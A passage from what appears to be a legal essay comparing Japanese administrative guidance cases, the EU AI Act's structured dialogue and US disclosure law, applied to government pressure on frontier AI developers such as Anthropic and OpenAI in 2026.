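Article 33 deals with officials who keep giving guidance to an applicant who has refused to follow it. It follows a case that began in October 1972, when a company applied to build a nine-storey apartment block in Tokyo. The law generally gave the city's building official 21 days to check whether the plans met the building code. If they did, the official had almost no discretion.

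Neighbours objected that the block would take their sunlight and make the street windier. City staff advised the company to settle with the neighbours, and it held more than ten meetings. According to Yamamoto's *A Study of the Illegality of Administrative Guidance*, the building official finished checking the plans on December 26 and found them lawful, but withheld the permit because of the talks. In February the city announced new height limits that would take effect on April 19. It said it would ask even existing applicants to redesign their buildings, and would issue no permit until they had settled with their neighbours.

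The company realised that the new limits might apply to its building if it kept waiting. On March 1, 1973, it asked the city's building review board to make the official act on its application. It also kept negotiating, agreed on March 30 to pay the neighbours compensation, and received its permit on April 2. It then sued the city for the cost of the delay.

On July 16, 1985, the Supreme Court of Japan unanimously upheld an award of damages. It reasoned that the official could hold the permit for a reasonable time while the company was cooperating voluntarily, even if the company had not clearly consented to the delay. But once the company had "sincerely and clearly" said that it would no longer accept guidance while its permit was held, the city could not make it wait. The request to the review board met that test, and the officials knew, or could easily have known, that it was neither an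 outburst nor a bargaining tactic. The permit came 97 days after the check ended, and the Court treated only the last 32 days of the delay as unlawful.

Under the ruling, a company can end the informal stage and still keep negotiating, as the company in this case did for a month after refusing. The ruling also makes clear when officials have to decide. OpenAI's objections to customer-by-customer approval would probably not have been clear enough to end that stage, because the company was still going along with the arrangement.

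The Court allowed an exception for special circumstances in which the builder's refusal to follow the advice would offend ordinary ideas of justice, given the harm to the builder and the public interest. Yamamoto objects that this is too vague, and that the Court should have started from the building law. On that view, the official had a duty to issue the permit if the plans met the code, and advice to talk to the neighbours could not justify a delay. The objection is persuasive where the law gives an applicant a right to a permit, but it has less force for frontier models, because no American statute requires a permit to release one or sets a deadline for a decision.

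A second ruling helps companies that are afraid to refuse. The city of Musashino, in western Tokyo, asked developers to contribute to the cost of schools, and said in its guidelines that it might deny water to those who did not follow them. In 1977 a landowner planning a small apartment building asked for a reduction, and the city told him there was no precedent for one. He paid about 15.2 million yen and later sued. The city had already refused water to another builder, and a court convicted the mayor of breaking the water supply law for that refusal.

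In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city had in effect tried to force the landowner to pay, although he had never formally refused. The court considered the wording of the guidelines, what had happened to the other builder, and the official's answer about precedent. This reasoning is close to the argument that OpenAI complied in June 2026 because of what had just happened to Anthropic. But the Musashino guidelines spelled out the penalty, and the law plainly did not allow the city to withhold water, while both points are less clear in OpenAI's case.

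### Whether companies feel free to refuse

Yamamoto thinks the Musashino ruling was wrong because guidance has no legal force, and the landowner should have refused to pay and gone to court. But Yamamoto concedes that people who privately object to guidance find it hard to refuse in practice.

Survey evidence supports that concession. In its *Recommendations* on how agencies were applying the Act, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2004) reported a survey of people who handled permits at 1,029 companies. Nine years after the Act took effect, 68 percent of the 373 who replied did not know that guidance was voluntary. Seventy had received guidance, and 42 of those had at some point complied without being convinced. Asked why, 26 of the 42 said they had assumed that one simply follows guidance, and 13 said they feared damaging relations with the agency. Five said officials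 had pressed them persistently, and two said officials had forced them to comply after they refused.

Most of the 42 had therefore not been threatened, and many may not have realised that they had a choice. One local government told the ministry's investigators that it did not tell recipients its guidance was guidance, because they would then treat it as voluntary and might not comply.

Companies rarely used the right to written guidance, and national agencies issued only six such documents between October 1994 and March 2002. About 77 percent of survey respondents had never heard of the right, though 83 percent said they would like to use it in future. Some of those who would not use it thought asking would spoil their relations with officials. A right that a company has to claim from its own regulator is weak for the same reason as a right to refuse, so requiring officials to provide the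 document without being asked would help more.

The survey is old, only about a third of the companies replied, and people who handle permits depend on officials more than most. The ministry concluded from a 2017 survey that agencies were generally applying the Act properly, but it surveyed the agencies, which are poorly placed to say whether companies feel free to refuse.

A more recent case involved security advice to LY Corporation, which runs LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan. LY's majority owner is a joint venture between Japan's SoftBank and South Korea's Naver. In 2023 attackers got into LY's systems through a Naver-linked company and stole users' data. The same ministry, which also regulates telecommunications, issued guidance to LY on March 5, 2024. On April 16 it issued a second document, *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Rigorous Protection of Secrecy of Communications and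 Cybersecurity* (2024), asking LY to act sooner.

The ministry's guidance also included a request for a review of Naver's "substantial capital control". Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, called a request to reduce that control "very unusual", according to Arab News Japan (2024), which described the request as a call to sell down Naver's stake. According to The Asia Business Daily, a ministry official told Yonhap News Agency that nothing in the text demanded a sale. The written guidance did not prevent disagreement about what the ministry wanted, but it gave both sides the same text to refer to.

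In July LY promised to separate its systems from Naver's by March 2026 and to end its outsourcing to Naver companies by the end of 2025. It also reported that both shareholders saw "difficulties" with any short-term change in ownership, according to The Korea Times (2024). Internet Governance Project's *Would LINE Become Another TikTok* (2024) attributes Naver's ability to keep its shares to the guidance being non-binding and to support from the South Korean government. It adds that Naver worried that Japan might turn to other legal measures. Even with another government's support, which few companies could count on, Naver did not refuse outright.

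Japan still uses guidance this way. On July 31, 2026, the ministry announced new written guidance to LY after another leak (*Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of Specified User Information*, 2026).

### Structured dialogue under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes informal talks part of a formal enforcement procedure. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk", including the most capable models. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

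Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before the Commission demands documents or other information. Article 93 allows the same before the Commission asks a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern. The dialogue is optional for the AI Office, so a developer cannot insist on one.

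These formal steps, which the Act calls "requests", are much closer to orders. A developer that ignores one, or gives misleading information in response, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act attaches no separate fine to declining the dialogue, but both sides know that a formal request can follow.

During an Article 93 dialogue, the developer of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic got a less secure deal in June 2026, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reimpose the export controls if circumstances changed. A European decision would have to state its grounds, and the company would have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. If the Commission imposes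 a fine, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Court review may be limited in practice. The Commission has long accepted binding commitments in competition cases, and in *Commission v Alrosa* (2010) the EU's highest court held that companies that offer commitments knowingly accept that these may go further than the Commission could have required. Judges may treat AI commitments the same way. A developer that feared a recall could then promise more than the law demands and find it hard to challenge that promise in court. It probably could not challenge the invitation to talk either, because EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects.

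The Act also requires the Commission to hear a developer before taking a measure against it, and normally to give it at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had 90 minutes, and neither Lutnick's letter nor the rules behind it provided for a hearing afterwards.

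Developers' duties under these rules began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, so they were only four months old in early December 2026. The Act does not require the AI Office to announce a dialogue, so a company could be in one without outsiders knowing. This protects the company's secrets, but it also makes it hard to tell whether officials are using the talks to get promises they could not lawfully demand.

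### Advisory committees and private calls in the United States

The main American law on outside advice to the executive branch is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It covers committees, panels and similar groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all the members work for the federal government. A covered committee needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep minutes and records that people can inspect. Officials can close a meeting that would reveal classified information or trade secrets.

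In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the appeals court in Washington held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when people give advice as a group, not when officials consult them as individuals. The Act therefore did not cover Andy Jassy's conversation with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Calls from five other companies would not have changed this if each gave only its own view. The same applies to the separate conversations that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had with President Trump before he delayed the June order.

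It is less clear whether the Act covered the meetings about the August framework. It probably did not apply if officials presented a nearly finished text and collected each company's comments, but it probably would have applied if they had asked a fixed group of developers for a joint recommendation. Officials who want privacy therefore have a reason to consult companies one at a time, which makes it harder for the companies to correct one another.

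Courts have been just as reluctant to make the White House disclose its part in policymaking. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerned limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. After the public comment period closed, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held further meetings, including one with President Jimmy Carter. Environmentalists argued that these secret contacts made the rule invalid. The appeals court in Washington held that the EPA did not have to add details of the president's meeting to the record, as long as the evidence in the record supported the rule. Judge Patricia Wald accepted that private pressure from a president might change which rule an agency chose when the evidence supported more than one. But she thought presidents need to be able to supervise agencies and talk to them frankly.

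Even under *Costle*, a statute can require an agency to disclose the information it relied on, and the court suggested that private contacts might need disclosure when an agency is deciding a dispute between particular parties. The protection in *Costle* also came from the public record, which judges could use to test the rule. Commerce's letter to Anthropic had no such record because Commerce made no rule and took no comments. The case therefore does little to justify keeping that decision secret, although it does not forbid it.

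Executive Order 12866 of 1993 already requires the White House office that reviews agencies' regulations to keep a public list of its substantive conversations with outsiders about rules under review. The list must include the date, the people involved and the subject. The requirement doesn't cover a call about withdrawing one company's model, because the call doesn't concern a rule under review.

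### Logs and written reasons

Several American proposals would extend this kind of record to official pressure on companies. Lakier describes model bills from civil liberties groups that would make federal officials disclose their contacts with social media companies about users' posts, what they asked for, and why. The 2023 House bill instead required officials to report such details to congressional committees and the head of their department. Lakier sees no reason to cover only social media. For AI, a law would also have to cover requests unrelated to speech, such as a request to delay a launch.

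Lakier would also consider requiring companies to report these contacts, modeled on a 2021 law that required many companies to disclose information to combat corruption and fraud. Comparing the two sides' reports would make it harder for either to leave out a threat. But a log of officials' requests would not include Jassy's warning if he volunteered it. A useful log would record contacts in both directions and who raised the subject, which the accounts of that call disagree about.

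A log could create a security risk by pointing attackers to an unfixed flaw. An entry showing that officials had asked a developer to withdraw a model over a jailbreak would encourage others to look for it. The usual answer is to delay publishing the details, as security researchers do. The log could record the date, the offices and the type of request immediately, and keep the technical report sealed until the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. If even the existence of a request was sensitive, a congressional committee or an inspector general could see the entry before it was published. The delay needs a limit, or officials could keep an entry secret for as long as a jailbreak stayed unfixed.

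In the United States, the Homeland Security Act lets the homeland security secretary exempt an advisory committee from the open-meeting rules, but the secretary must still publish the committee's purpose and membership. The White House could likewise disclose which companies it consults on frontier models, and for what purpose, while keeping the discussions private.

A log doesn't have to slow anyone down either, because an official can call the company first and log the call that evening. Written reasons take longer, but the Fable 5 case suggests not much longer. Commerce produced its formal letter in an afternoon, and one more paragraph could have described the risk and what would remove it. If part of the evidence was classified, Commerce could have shown that part to Anthropic employees with security clearances. Japan sensibly doesn't require officials to put a request in writing when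 they ask someone to act on the spot.

A fuller record could make officials more cautious about giving useful warnings. As a remedy that requires no new law, Lakier points to FBI guidelines that told staff to make clear to social media platforms that the bureau's information and advice were not coercive. Companies could likewise limit which employees may act on an official's request, so that one nervous executive cannot agree to it during a call.

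### Emergency orders and appeals

A stronger objection to hearings and appeals is that they are slow. Ten working days is too long to wait if someone is using a model to attack hospitals. Voluntary requests were not always enough in Japan during the COVID-19 pandemic. Authorities could recommend closures and publicly name businesses that ignored the recommendations, and in February 2021 parliament added orders backed by fines.

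An invented example shows why it can make sense to act first and hold the hearing later. Suppose a dangerous model left online would cause $50 million of harm a day, and taking a safe model offline would cost its users and developer $5 million a day. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 percent, the expected cost is $5 million a day if it stays online and $4.5 million if it is removed, so officials should remove it. If a week of tests lowers that chance to 2 percent, the expected costs become $1 million and $4.9 million, and officials should restore it. Removing the model can be right even when the evidence is weak, but only if someone must review the evidence again soon.

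A short emergency order would force that second look. American judges issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side when the danger is immediate. In federal court these normally expire after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend them. Under a similar limit, the controls on Anthropic would have expired on June 26, the day Commerce partly relaxed them. Officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 should stay offline for four more days. But without a strict limit on renewals, an agency could repeat a "temporary" order until the company gave in.

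An appeal can follow the emergency order, so it need not delay the government's response. Judges can read classified or technical evidence in private to avoid exposing flaws, but the company cannot answer evidence it has not seen. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue on the company's behalf, or a judge could ask an independent laboratory to repeat the test.

None of this helps a company that receives only a request, because it has no decision to appeal. The Shinagawa ruling suggests a remedy. A statute could let a developer tell an agency that it refuses a request and wants a decision, and give the agency a few days to issue an order with reasons or drop the request. The agency could still issue an emergency order if the danger was real. Companies that feared for their contracts might not use the procedure, just as Japanese companies rarely asked for written guidance, but those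 that did would get a document they could take to court.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed much broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulated. Anthropic might well cope with the rules more easily than a small competitor, though they would bind it too.

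Amodei's plan partly answers both objections. Evaluators inside a laboratory could examine a flaw without publishing it. Officials with the power to block training could act before a dangerous model was finished, when they might have more time to hear the developer's case. But that power would also make informal requests more effective, because a developer would have more to lose by refusing.

Lakier therefore considers limits on officials' discretion perhaps the most important reform. Judge David Bazelon, who heard many appeals from the Federal Communications Commission's decisions, concluded that the agency's power over broadcasters came mainly from its broad, largely unchecked freedom to help or harm them. If a law let officials block training only on published grounds and after specified tests, they would have less to threaten companies with in a phone call. They would also have less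 room to respond to dangers that Congress had not foreseen, which is the best argument for pairing the law with a short-term emergency power.
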